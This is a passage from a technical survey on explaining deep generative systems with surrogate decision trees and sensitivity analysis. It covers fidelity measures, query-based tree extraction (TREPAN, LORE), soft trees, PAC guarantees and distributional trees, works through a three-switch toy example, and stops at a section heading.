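# Decision trees and sensitivity analysis as surrogate explanations of deep generative systems

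## Deep generative systems, surrogate models and sensitivity analysis

A deep generative system is a computer program that produces new images, text, sound or designs with a neural network trained on existing examples. The network may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and reading them does not reveal why a particular prompt produced a particular picture. Researchers therefore often study such a system by feeding it chosen inputs, recording the outputs and describing the relation between the two. Two long-established tools for this are decision trees and sensitivity analysis. A decision tree fitted to the recorded inputs and outputs gives a short set of rules that imitates the system. Sensitivity analysis scores each input by how strongly it affects the output. Both tools were developed largely through work on classifiers and engineering simulators, and much of the evidence on how well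 they work still comes from those fields.

### What the system computes

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on one family of these systems, describes deep generative models as networks that learn the probability distribution behind a set of high-dimensional data. On this view, a collection of photographs is a sample from an unknown distribution over all possible photographs. Training adjusts the network until its distribution is close to the unknown one, and the network generates a new photograph by drawing a sample from its distribution.

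Drawing a sample takes randomness, so the system has two kinds of input. The condition c is whatever the user sets: a prompt, a class label such as "cat", the span that a bridge must cover. The latent variable z is a list of hidden numbers, normally random ones, that the network turns into an output. With x for the output, the system is a function

x = G(c, z).

Together, c and z determine x, so if the same prompt gives two different pictures, z must have differed between the runs. The main families of generative model all fit this notation, though z takes a different form in each.

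A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an example into a distribution over a few latent variables, and the decoder turns latent variables back into data. Training favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the encoder's distribution close to a simple one, usually the standard normal. To generate a new example, the user draws z from the standard normal and runs only the decoder, which serves as G. In a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), both networks also receive c.

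A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell real examples from generated ones. The generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator misclassifies as real. After training, only the generator is used, and it maps z directly to x. In GANs, z is small, and the survey *Generative AI in Depth* (2025) gives about 100 numbers as a common size.

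Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, learn from examples to which developers have added noise in many small steps. The network learns to remove this noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. The latent variable z consists of the starting noise and any fresh noise added along the way. The starting noise alone has as many numbers as the image, or 786,432 for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Latent diffusion models run the process in a compressed space, which still leaves thousands of numbers. An analyst can examine 100 latent variables one at a time, but with a diffusion model it is more practical to treat z as a single block of randomness and explain the effect of c.

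A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far, and the program then picks a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the Gumbel-max trick to make z explicit in this procedure. The program adds an independent random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest sum. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which gives each token exactly the probability it had under ordinary sampling. The added numbers form z and contain all the randomness, so the text is a fixed function of the prompt and z.

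*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this separation to generate variants of student writing. The program recovers the noise behind a reference text, changes the target grade in the prompt and replays the same noise, so that the new text stays similar to the old one apart from the effect of the new grade. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two sampling procedures can match in the probability they assign to each text under every prompt and still produce different texts when they replay the noise under a changed prompt. Claims about what the same run would have produced with another prompt therefore depend on the sampling procedure, whereas claims about the average output for a prompt do not.

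Engineers have long used stochastic simulators, such as models of earthquake ground motion, which return different results each time they run on the same inputs. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) attributes this variation to latent variables inside the model that are not listed as inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) explains that including them as inputs makes the simulator a deterministic function. In ground-motion models, these latent variables are often hundreds or thousands of standard normal numbers. The deterministic function has the same form as G(c, z), which is why methods for simulators are candidates for explaining generators.

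### Choosing a summary output

Explaining a classifier starts from a single number or label. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant can ask what change to the application would have reversed the decision, and "a loan smaller by $16,000" is a complete answer. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, tried to apply this kind of explanation to language models and met two obstacles that affect every method in this field. A language model's output is a whole document, so "a different output" has no clear meaning. The output also varies between runs, so running the same prompt again may produce the change that the explanation was supposed to account for.

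Their way out of the first difficulty is to attach a scoring program to the generator. The score might be the cost of a design, the brightness of an image or the topic of a text. With s for the scoring program, the explanation is about

y = s(x) = s(G(c, z)),

the summary output. Engineers do the same when they reduce a simulation to a "quantity of interest". Generator and scorer together form a system with one output number, which is the kind of system that decision trees and sensitivity analysis can handle.

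The second difficulty also requires choosing which property of the output distribution to explain, because a random y has a whole distribution for each prompt. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and scored the sentiment of each story with a classifier. Most stories were negative, but not all. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, so that word explains the negative tone if the average is the property of interest. Yet the shortened prompt still produced a good number of negative stories. If the question had been how to make very negative stories rare, the method would have returned a different explanation or none. The average would be an even worse guide for a prompt that produces toxic text in 3 or 4 percent of runs, where the share of toxic outputs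 matters.

An explanation of a generator therefore covers only the y that someone chose and the feature of y's distribution that they examined. A finding about sentiment does not show whether the stories are coherent. The scorer's errors also affect the result. If the sentiment classifier misclassifies sarcasm, the explanation reflects both the language model's behaviour and the classifier's errors. Goethals and colleagues assume that an adequate classifier exists, which is reasonable for brightness or cost but less safe for political slant.

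### Surrogate models and decision trees

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to reproduce the outputs of the system under study. The analyst selects inputs, runs the system on each, and trains the simpler model on the resulting input-output pairs. Because the training labels come from the system rather than from the world, the surrogate also imitates the system's errors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the original system the "teacher", and other authors use the terms proxy models, shadow models or model extraction.

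The word "surrogate" has two meanings, which causes confusion. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, note that engineers use it for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, whereas in explainable machine learning it means a readable stand-in. An emulator saves computing time, but it may itself be a neural network as opaque as the simulation it replaces, and so still need explaining.

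The most common readable surrogate is a decision tree, which makes a prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. For an image generator with brightness as y, a tree might first test whether the prompt contains the word "night". If so, it predicts a brightness of 0.2. If not, it tests for the word "snow" and predicts 0.8 if the word is present and 0.5 if it is absent. A reader can follow every path from the first test to the prediction, which is impossible with the network.

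This tree would be a global surrogate, one that imitates the system over its whole input range. A shallow global tree may be too crude for a complicated system, and an alternative is a local surrogate, which imitates the system only near one case. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, runs the system on variations of a single input, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. Even a local surrogate can match the system poorly. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, applied LIME to a classifier trained on simulated data. In one case the classifier gave a probability of 0.16 and the local model 0.13. In another, the figures were 0.30 and 0.47, and the local model also gave a fairly large role to an input that was pure noise.

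The name for this match is fidelity: how closely the surrogate's answers agree with the system's on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures it for classifiers as the average squared difference between the two predicted probabilities,

D = average of (surrogate's answer − system's answer)²,

over inputs drawn from a distribution that the analyst must specify. A smaller D means higher fidelity. The choice of distribution can change the verdict. Burger trained a small neural network to classify points in a plane and fitted a local surrogate around each of 50 points. Averaged over all the sampled surroundings, the squared disagreement was 0.054. Close to the 50 points themselves, where the explanation was supposed to hold, it was 0.109, about twice as large. A fidelity figure quoted without its inputs is therefore close to useless.

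A surrogate can match a system closely even when the system is wrong about the world, because it can copy spurious patterns perfectly. High fidelity also does not guarantee stability, meaning that the explanation changes little when the analyst recomputes it from fresh samples. Perfect fidelity is possible in special cases. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that for any random forest, a model that combines many trees, there is a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. There is no comparable result for a tree fitted to a neural network. Hall warns that few theoretical guarantees connect such a tree to its model and advises analysts to always report the error.

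When a system is random, a surrogate that receives only c cannot predict the part of y that comes from z. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that existing workflows for simulators often fail to separate this noise from the surrogate's error, and so risk presenting noise as an explanation.

### Sensitivity analysis

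Saltelli (2015) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output can be apportioned to different sources of uncertainty in its input. The analyst varies the inputs and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output, y, each input causes. In a local analysis, the analyst makes small changes around one starting point, and the basic measure is the derivative of y with respect to an input. In a global analysis, the analyst varies all inputs over their full distributions, and the most common measures are shares of the variance of y. The first-order index is the share that one input explains on its own, and the total index adds the share that it explains in combination with other inputs.

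In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues allow the output to be any function of what the model returns, which includes a summary of a generator's output. They also describe a heuristic behind much of this work, the "sparsity of factors", which holds that very often only a few inputs significantly influence a given output. If that holds for a generator with forty settings, a sensitivity analysis can identify the few that matter most. Some of the literature on generators uses "sensitivity analysis" in an unrelated sense. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025), it refers to how a model's images would change if its training set had contained more or fewer of certain examples. The sections below use the term only for the effect of inputs on a finished system.

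A surrogate is a proposed rule that the system follows at least roughly, whereas sensitivity analysis measures which inputs matter and by how much. Suppose that the time of day in the prompt accounts for 60 percent of the variance in an image's brightness. That figure does not show whether "night" darkens the picture or "noon" brightens it, but a tree would. However, the tree does not directly measure how much brightness varies among pictures made from the same prompt.

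Analysts often combine surrogate models with sensitivity analysis. A global sensitivity analysis can require thousands of runs, so they train a fast emulator on a few hundred and analyse that instead. The result describes the emulator, but Saves and colleagues stress that the aim is still to explain the underlying system. How far the emulator can stand in for that system depends on the emulator's fidelity to it.

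### Generators as subject and as tool

Papers that mention both generative models and explanation fall into two easily confused groups. Papers in the first group explain the generator itself. They include the work on prompts by Goethals and colleagues and *PXGen* (2025), which presents a method for explaining trained VAEs, GANs and diffusion models without access to their internals. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) also belongs to this group and examines how the words of a prompt or an editing instruction shape the resulting text or image.

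Other papers use generative models to explain something else. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) uses them to produce example images that explain an image classifier's decisions. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) combines an autoencoder with a decision tree. The autoencoder supplies a compact set of latent variables, and the tree learns rules in terms of them. These rules explain an image classifier rather than the autoencoder, so good results are evidence about explaining classifiers.

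A generative model can also be both the surrogate and the system being explained. *Design Space Exploration and Explanation via Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2022) describes a CVAE that researchers at ETH Zurich trained on 18,000 synthetic designs for a pedestrian bridge. The network stands in for slow engineering calculations by predicting the performance of a given design and proposing designs for a requested performance. The researchers then applied sensitivity analysis to the CVAE to show designers how features and performance are related. A mistake in either the CVAE's approximation of the bridge or the sensitivity analysis would mislead the designer.

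### A small example

Real generators are poor test cases for an explanation method, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. A made-up system with a known formula avoids the problem. Let c1, c2 and c3 be three switches that the user controls. Each takes the value −1 or +1 with equal chance, independently of the others, which gives eight equally likely settings. Let z be standard normal noise, with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn afresh on every run. The summary output is

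y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z.

An analyst can set the switches and observe y, but cannot see the formula or control z. From the runs alone, the analyst wants to learn which switches affect y, how strongly, and whether each has an effect on its own or only in combination with another. The analyst also wants to know how much y varies when all three switches are fixed, and what rule predicts the average y for each of the eight settings. A second analyst with new runs should get the same answers.

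## Fitting a decision tree to a model by querying it

To fit a surrogate tree, the analyst chooses a distribution over inputs, draws a sample from it, runs the system on each sampled input and records the outputs as labels. A tree-growing algorithm splits the labelled sample step by step, and pruning removes the splits that contribute too little. The analyst then runs the system on fresh inputs to measure how closely the tree agrees with it. For a generator, the inputs are the conditions c and the label is the summary output y. This section assumes that y is fixed for each condition, for example because the analyst averages it over many runs, and the next section covers variation between runs.

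### Choosing the inputs

A readable tree can contain only a few tests, and the algorithm places them where they improve the fit on the sampled inputs. The distribution from which those inputs are drawn therefore determines which of the model's behaviour the tree reproduces.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) measured the effect of this choice on sets of if-then rules, which are closely related to decision trees. They trained small neural networks on three medical datasets and used an evolutionary search to find rules that reproduced the networks' answers. In one test on heart disease, rules fitted to the network's answers on real patient records classified 90.0 percent of held-out patients correctly, compared with 83.5 percent for rules fitted to its answers on random points drawn from within each feature's range. Across the three datasets, random points gave lower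 accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. These figures measure agreement with the true diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence about fidelity. According to the researchers, the networks had learned little about regions with few patients, and random points made the rules imitate the networks' erratic answers there.

An analyst can query an image generator with prompts that people have typed or with random combinations of words. Real prompts suit an explanation of the generator's everyday behaviour, while random combinations may be better for finding rare failures.

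### Growing and pruning the tree

The algorithm starts with all the labelled points in one group and considers every available yes-or-no test. A test divides a group S of n points into two parts, L and R, with n_L and n_R points. If the answers are numbers, the usual score for a test is the reduction in variance,

gain = Var(S) − (n_L/n)·Var(L) − (n_R/n)·Var(R),

where Var is the variance of the recorded answers in a group. The algorithm applies the test with the highest gain and repeats the search within each part. A group that it does not split further becomes a leaf, which predicts the group's average answer. The procedure is greedy: it chooses each test for its immediate gain and never revisits the choice.

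If the answers are labels, a measure of impurity replaces the variance. A common measure for two labels is the entropy −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), where q is the share of points with the first label. It is zero when all the points have the same label and largest when they are split evenly between the two.

A tree that grows until every leaf contains only points with the same label also fits chance patterns in the sample. To prune it, the analyst holds back some of the labelled points and cuts every branch whose removal does not increase the error on them. Hall notes that specialised training methods exist, but that cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the tree to part of the sample and tests it on the rest, is often enough in practice.

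The fresh queries at the end give the fidelity. For labels, this is the share of queries on which tree and system agree. For numbers, a common measure rescales the average squared disagreement D from the previous section:

R² = 1 − D / (variance of the system's answers).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the tree does no better than always predicting the average answer. A tree that does worse than that has a negative value.

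Besides following single paths, analysts use a tree's layout as a guide to the system. According to Hall, they conventionally assume that inputs appearing high in the tree and often are important, and that inputs directly above or below one another interact. Hall tried this on simulated data in which products among four inputs determined the label and eight other inputs were noise. The surrogate tree for a classifier trained on these data prominently displayed the four inputs that determined the label.

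### Why querying helps

Ordinary tree learning has less data for each split as the tree grows. If each split divides the points evenly, a sample of 1,000 leaves about 31 points per group after five levels and about one after ten, so the deepest splits are largely due to chance. An analyst who can query the system can avoid this by generating as many new inputs as a split requires, all satisfying the tests on the path to that node. If a path in a tree for an image generator reads "contains 'night', does not contain 'snow'", the analyst writes more prompts about snowless nights and runs them.

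The idea dates from the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm for explaining neural network classifiers. In the paper's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 points before choosing each split, adding generated points to the real examples that reached the node. It drew each feature of a generated point separately from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. This sampling method is simple, but it ignores correlations between features, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality.

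TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. For each unexpanded node it estimates

reach × (1 − fidelity),

the share of all inputs that arrive at the node multiplied by the rate of disagreement there, and it expands the node with the highest value. Growth at a node stops when further queries show with high confidence that nearly all its points have one label. A test can also combine conditions in the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which makes the tree smaller but each test harder to read.

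Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. The networks had at most 40 hidden units, and the TREPAN trees had at most 15 tests.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
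| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four datasets, the trees fitted to the network predicted the true labels more accurately than the trees fitted to the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. On the protein-coding data, C4.5's trees used an average of 155 tests, while TREPAN's used 10. The promoter tree still disagreed with its network on one held-out example in seven, and these networks were tiny by current standards.

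Two decades later, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) applied a similar strategy to a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its algorithm actively samples new points as the tree grows. The resulting trees were substantially more accurate than those of several baselines, and participants in a user study found them at least as interpretable. One tree also revealed a causal problem in the diabetes model, and a physician confirmed the problem.

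*Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a companion paper by Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), proves that under mild assumptions the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree as the number of generated points grows. The exact greedy tree is the one the greedy procedure would build with unlimited labelled points. Enough queries therefore make errors caused by small samples negligible. The theorem does not guarantee that the exact greedy tree resembles the system, and in some cases it does not.

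### A pattern that a greedy tree can miss

The three-switch system from the previous section is a case in point. Its noise averages to zero, so the average output for each setting is 2·c1 + c2·c3:

| c2 | c3 | Average y when c1 = +1 | Average y when c1 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The eight averages have mean 0 and variance 5. Splitting on c1 produces two groups with means 2 and −2, each with variance 1. The gain is 5 − 1 = 4, or 0.8 of the variance.

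Within the group where c1 = +1, a split on c2 puts the values 3 and 1 on one side and 1 and 3 on the other. Both sides have mean 2 and variance 1, just like the group before the split, so the gain is zero. The same holds for c3 and for the other group. An algorithm that stops when no split has a positive gain returns a tree with two leaves, which predicts 2 or −2 and is wrong by exactly 1 for every setting. Its R² is fairly high, at 0.8, but someone reading the tree would conclude that c2 and c3 have no effect.

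The complete tree tests c1, then c2, then c3, and its eight leaves match the eight averages exactly. The test on c2 has zero gain, but it lets the test on c3 remove all the remaining variance. An algorithm can find this tree by growing to a fixed depth regardless of gain and pruning afterwards. Pruning can compare the whole branch with a single leaf and keep the pair of tests. This works with three switches, but with forty the algorithm would have no reason to pick c2 over the many irrelevant switches whose gain is also zero.

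The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes algorithms that look further ahead by searching for the best tree as a whole, and a hybrid called SPLIT that searches exactly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves. In several studies of ordinary prediction, optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones. According to the survey, many of these methods would work for surrogates if the system's answers replaced the true labels. Compound tests like TREPAN's also help. Within either group, the test "c2 and c3 are both +1" has a gain of 1/3, which is enough for a greedy algorithm to keep splitting.

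The queries contain the information that the greedy algorithm misses. Flipping c2 while keeping c1 and c3 fixed changes the average output by 2, but the algorithm's score averages over c3, so the positive and negative changes cancel.

### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree changes its prediction abruptly at each threshold, whereas many systems respond gradually. A soft decision tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a weight between 0 and 1 and blends the predictions of its leaves. For a single test of whether an input u exceeds a threshold α, a simple version is

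prediction = w·a + (1 − w)·b, with w = ½·(1 + tanh(γ·(u − α))),

where a and b are the predictions of the two leaves. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and γ sets how sharply. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and the input is 0.6. With γ = 20, w is 0.98 and the test is almost a firm yes. With γ = 1, w is only 0.55, so the prediction is close to an even mixture of the two leaves.

Smooth tests let gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjust all the thresholds and leaves together instead of choosing the tests one at a time. They also make the tree harder to read. A reader can still follow the path with the largest weights, but other leaves also contribute to the prediction, and they contribute a lot when γ is small.

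In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) convert an ordinary tree into a small neural network. The first layer has one unit for each test, the second has one unit for each leaf, and the output layer combines the leaves' average answers. With hard thresholds, the network reproduces the tree exactly. They then replace the thresholds with tanh and retrain the network on the system's answers. The retraining is essential, because in an illustration with wine data, the converted tree drew irregular boundaries between the classes until gradient descent adjusted it.

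### Local trees and the rules read from them

A decision tree can also serve as a local surrogate. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) developed LORE, which uses a tree this way for binary classifiers. LORE generates inputs near the case being explained, labels them with the classifier's answers and fits an ordinary decision tree to them.

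A genetic algorithm generates the inputs. It begins with copies of the case c and repeatedly selects, recombines and randomly alters them for ten generations. In the first run, it scores each candidate c′ by

fitness(c′) = same(c′) + 1 − d(c, c′) − copy(c′).

Here same is 1 if the system gives c′ and c the same label, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and copy is 1 if c′ is identical to c. A second run rewards candidates with the opposite label. Together, the two runs produce a balanced sample concentrated near the boundary where the system's label changes, so the tree can learn where that boundary lies.

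The explanation comes from the paths of the tree. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application the system has refused. The applicant's own path and the paths that end in approval are:

| Tests on the path | Answer | Tests the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 | deny | 0 |
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | grant | 1 |
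| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | grant | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, job = other | grant | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1500 | grant | 2 |

The rule in the first row explains the refusal. LORE takes the approval paths with the fewest failed tests as counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the answer. Here, the applicant would need either an income above 900 or a different kind of job. Both rules come from the tree, and the system may answer differently, so the analyst should confirm each one by running the system on the altered application.

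Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on support vector machines, random forests and neural networks that classified people in three datasets. On German credit data, the local tree matched the classifier on the case being explained 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for a single global tree. On data about criminal defendants, the figures were 94.2 and 90.2 percent, and the local trees had an average depth of 4.7, compared with 12 for the global tree. The local trees were smaller and somewhat more faithful, but on the credit data about one in thirteen contradicted the decision it was meant to explain. The paper also reports a much larger advantage in general fidelity (0.99 against 0.57 on the credit data), but those scores come from the points used to fit each tree, so they are a poor guide to agreement on new queries.

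Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested their neural trees in a similar role, as replacements for the linear model in LIME. They used the trees to explain a neural network with four hidden layers, trained on each of eight tabular datasets. They measured fidelity as R² on altered versions of each case, and stability as the average cosine similarity between the importance scores from repeated runs. A stability of 1 means that every run gave the inputs the same relative importance.

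| Dataset | Fidelity, linear model | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
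| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets and beat the linear model on seven. On Diabetes and Ames Housing, the linear model had much higher fidelity than the ordinary tree, probably because the network's response there was close to a straight line, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The neural tree made up much of that difference. On Wine and Digits, even the neural tree left more than 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

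The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs on several datasets, most clearly on Digits, where the linear model's stability was 0.980. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute this to the neural tree's flexibility, which lets it follow details of each random sample. They consider the variation acceptable, but it is a drawback for someone who receives only one explanation. A later section covers unstable and deceptive explanations.

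### What theory guarantees

Testing a finished tree on new queries gives the simplest guarantee of how often it agrees with the system. If the two agree on 900 of 1,000 new inputs, the true rate of agreement is between about 88 and 92 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the system, but it holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

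Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, derive a guarantee that does not need a separate test sample. It belongs to the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, in which a learner must, with high probability, be nearly right. Let H be the set of trees under consideration and |H| their number. The analyst draws m inputs independently, with m at least k/ε and

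m ≥ (1/ε)·[ln(|H|·(k + 1)·ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree in H that mislabels at most k of the m inputs disagrees with the system on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. This result assumes that some tree in H matches the system exactly.

They applied the bound to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in blanks in text. Each sentence had the form "[blank] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]", and the answer was whether the model chose "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give 360 sentences, which they encoded with 22 yes-or-no features. They set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 and took the number of trees with n tests to be n^22. For three tests and no permitted errors, the bound is 5·ln(3^22·0.2/0.1), or about 124 samples. For 18 tests and 15 permitted errors, it is 546 samples.

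Occupation mattered most. By the authors' count, the rule that a nurse is "she" made up half of the extracted rules, followed by rules that an industrialist, a footballer and a boxer are "he". This agrees with an earlier study that extracted rules from the same models by another method. The guarantee adds little here. It allows disagreement on one sentence in five, and the larger samples exceed the 360 possible sentences, so the authors could have queried every sentence and measured the fidelity exactly. The guarantee would be more useful when there are too many possible inputs to list.

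The guarantee requires all inputs to come from one fixed distribution. This also conflicts with the main advantage of querying, which lets TREPAN generate extra inputs for particular nodes. Ozaki and colleagues note that generating these inputs changes the sample space, and they leave combining the guarantee with this technique to future work.

Computing time is a separate problem. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies when an algorithm can efficiently convert a network into a simpler model. If a system has d yes-or-no inputs and only k of them matter, queries can recover it exactly with a number of runs that grows roughly as k·log d + 2^k, while learning it from noisy random examples is thought to take at least on the order of d^k operations. This result is encouraging for querying if the factors are as sparse as the previous section describes.

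Finding a small decision tree through queries alone is NP-hard, even if the network computes exactly the same function as the tree, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by looking inside the network. The method assumes that for every path starting at the root of the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 when an input passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can then recover the tree in time polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the tree, provided that the inputs are uniformly distributed. For other distributions, the time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth. Boix-Adserà confirmed that the algorithm works on networks trained to imitate a tree. It does not help with a generator that analysts can reach only through its prompts, or with a network whose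 behaviour no small tree matches.

Exact agreement is hard to verify even when the system is itself made of trees. An algorithm can easily check whether two single trees always give the same answer by comparing their leaves. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that deciding whether one tree matches a given ensemble of trees on every input is NP-hard. Algorithms that build an exactly matching tree for a random forest therefore have no guarantee of finishing quickly. One way to reduce the work is to require exact agreement only in part of the input space, such as the regions that contain real data.

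## Decision trees for systems that give a different output each time

The previous section assumed that each condition has one fixed output. A generator that draws fresh noise on every run gives different outputs for the same condition, so the analyst has to decide what a leaf should predict. The analyst also needs to know how much of the variation a better tree could capture, and how much no tree could capture from the conditions alone.

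### What a leaf can store

A leaf can store the average summary output, the most frequent label or a whole distribution. Duchemin and Obozinski (2025), in *Efficient distributional regression trees learning algorithms for calibrated non-parametric probabilistic forecasts*, describe a general rule that gives the fitting criterion for each. The analyst chooses a loss, which is the cost of storing the answer a when a run returns y. The score of a group S of runs is the lowest average loss that any single stored answer can achieve:

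H(S) = min over a of [average of loss(a, y) over the runs in S].

The tree-growing algorithm then computes the gain of a split as before, with H in place of the variance.

| Stored answer | Loss for one run | Score H of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (y − a)² | Variance |
| Most frequent label | 0 if the label is a, otherwise 1 | Share of runs with any other label |
| Quantile at level τ | τ·(y − a) if y ≥ a, otherwise (1 − τ)·(a − y) | Lowest average of this loss |
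| Cumulative distribution F | Area under the squared gap between F and a step from 0 to 1 at y | Half the average distance between two runs drawn at random from the group |

An average doesn't show how much the outputs vary. For example, one prompt may always give a medium-bright picture, while another gives either a very dark or a very bright one, and both can have an average brightness of 0.5. According to *Interpolating Conditional Density Trees* (2013), trees that store averages may be adequate if the distribution is close to a bell curve, or if the user needs a single guess and is penalized by its squared error.

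The most frequent label does not show what happens in a minority of runs. Suppose that 10 percent of a language model's texts are toxic, and that one test on the prompt splits the texts into a half with 1 percent toxic texts and a half with 19 percent. "Harmless" is the most frequent label in both halves, so the overall share of other labels is 10 percent before and after the split, and the gain is zero. The split does give a gain when impurity is measured by entropy, as in the previous section, but the tree still prints "harmless" in both leaves unless it also stores the share of each label.

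A quantile suits questions about extremes. With τ = 0.95, the penalty for a stored answer that is too low is 19 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best answer is the value that 95 percent of runs stay below. The last row of the table, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), covers all quantiles at once.

The difference shows if we add a fourth switch to the three-switch example, one that doesn't change the average output but raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 3. Within a group where the other three switches are fixed, the variance is 5, the average of 1 and 9. Splitting on the new switch leaves the average variance at 5, so it gives no gain in an algorithm that scores splits by variance. But the split lowers the CRPS from 1.195 to 1.128, so an algorithm that uses CRPS would make it.

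One compromise that takes little computation is to grow an ordinary tree for the average and then keep all the recorded outputs in each leaf. Duchemin and Obozinski point out that the splits then follow changes in the average and may miss changes in the rest of the distribution. Their algorithm scores every threshold on an input by CRPS in time proportional to n·log n for n runs, so fitting whole distributions need not be slow. Almost any split appears to help a little on the runs used to choose it, even if it only sorts random fluctuations, and noise makes this problem worse. They correct for it by scoring each run against a prediction computed without that run, and they stop growing the tree when no corrected gain is positive.

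In *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) store a histogram in every leaf. Their criterion is the total number of bits needed to encode the tree, its histograms, and the outputs given the tree. An extra leaf or bar lowers this total only if it saves more bits in encoding the outputs than it adds to the encoding of the tree and histograms. In a tree for medical costs, a reader can compare the histograms for smokers and non-smokers directly.

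Yang and van Leeuwen tested the method on 14 public datasets rather than on a generator. On 12 of them, it gave held-out values a higher probability than did trees that split on averages and had histograms added afterwards, and on most datasets it needed fewer leaves. When they added irrelevant inputs, their trees almost never split on them. The method is limited by its histograms, which have fixed ends and assign zero probability to anything outside them.

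Estimating a distribution also requires more runs. An outcome that occurs in 3 percent of runs has a 54 percent chance of not appearing in a leaf with 20 runs. A leaf usually pools several conditions, so a histogram with two peaks is ambiguous. Every condition in the leaf may produce both kinds of output, or half the conditions may produce one kind and half the other, and only in the second case does the leaf need another split.

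### The ceiling on fit

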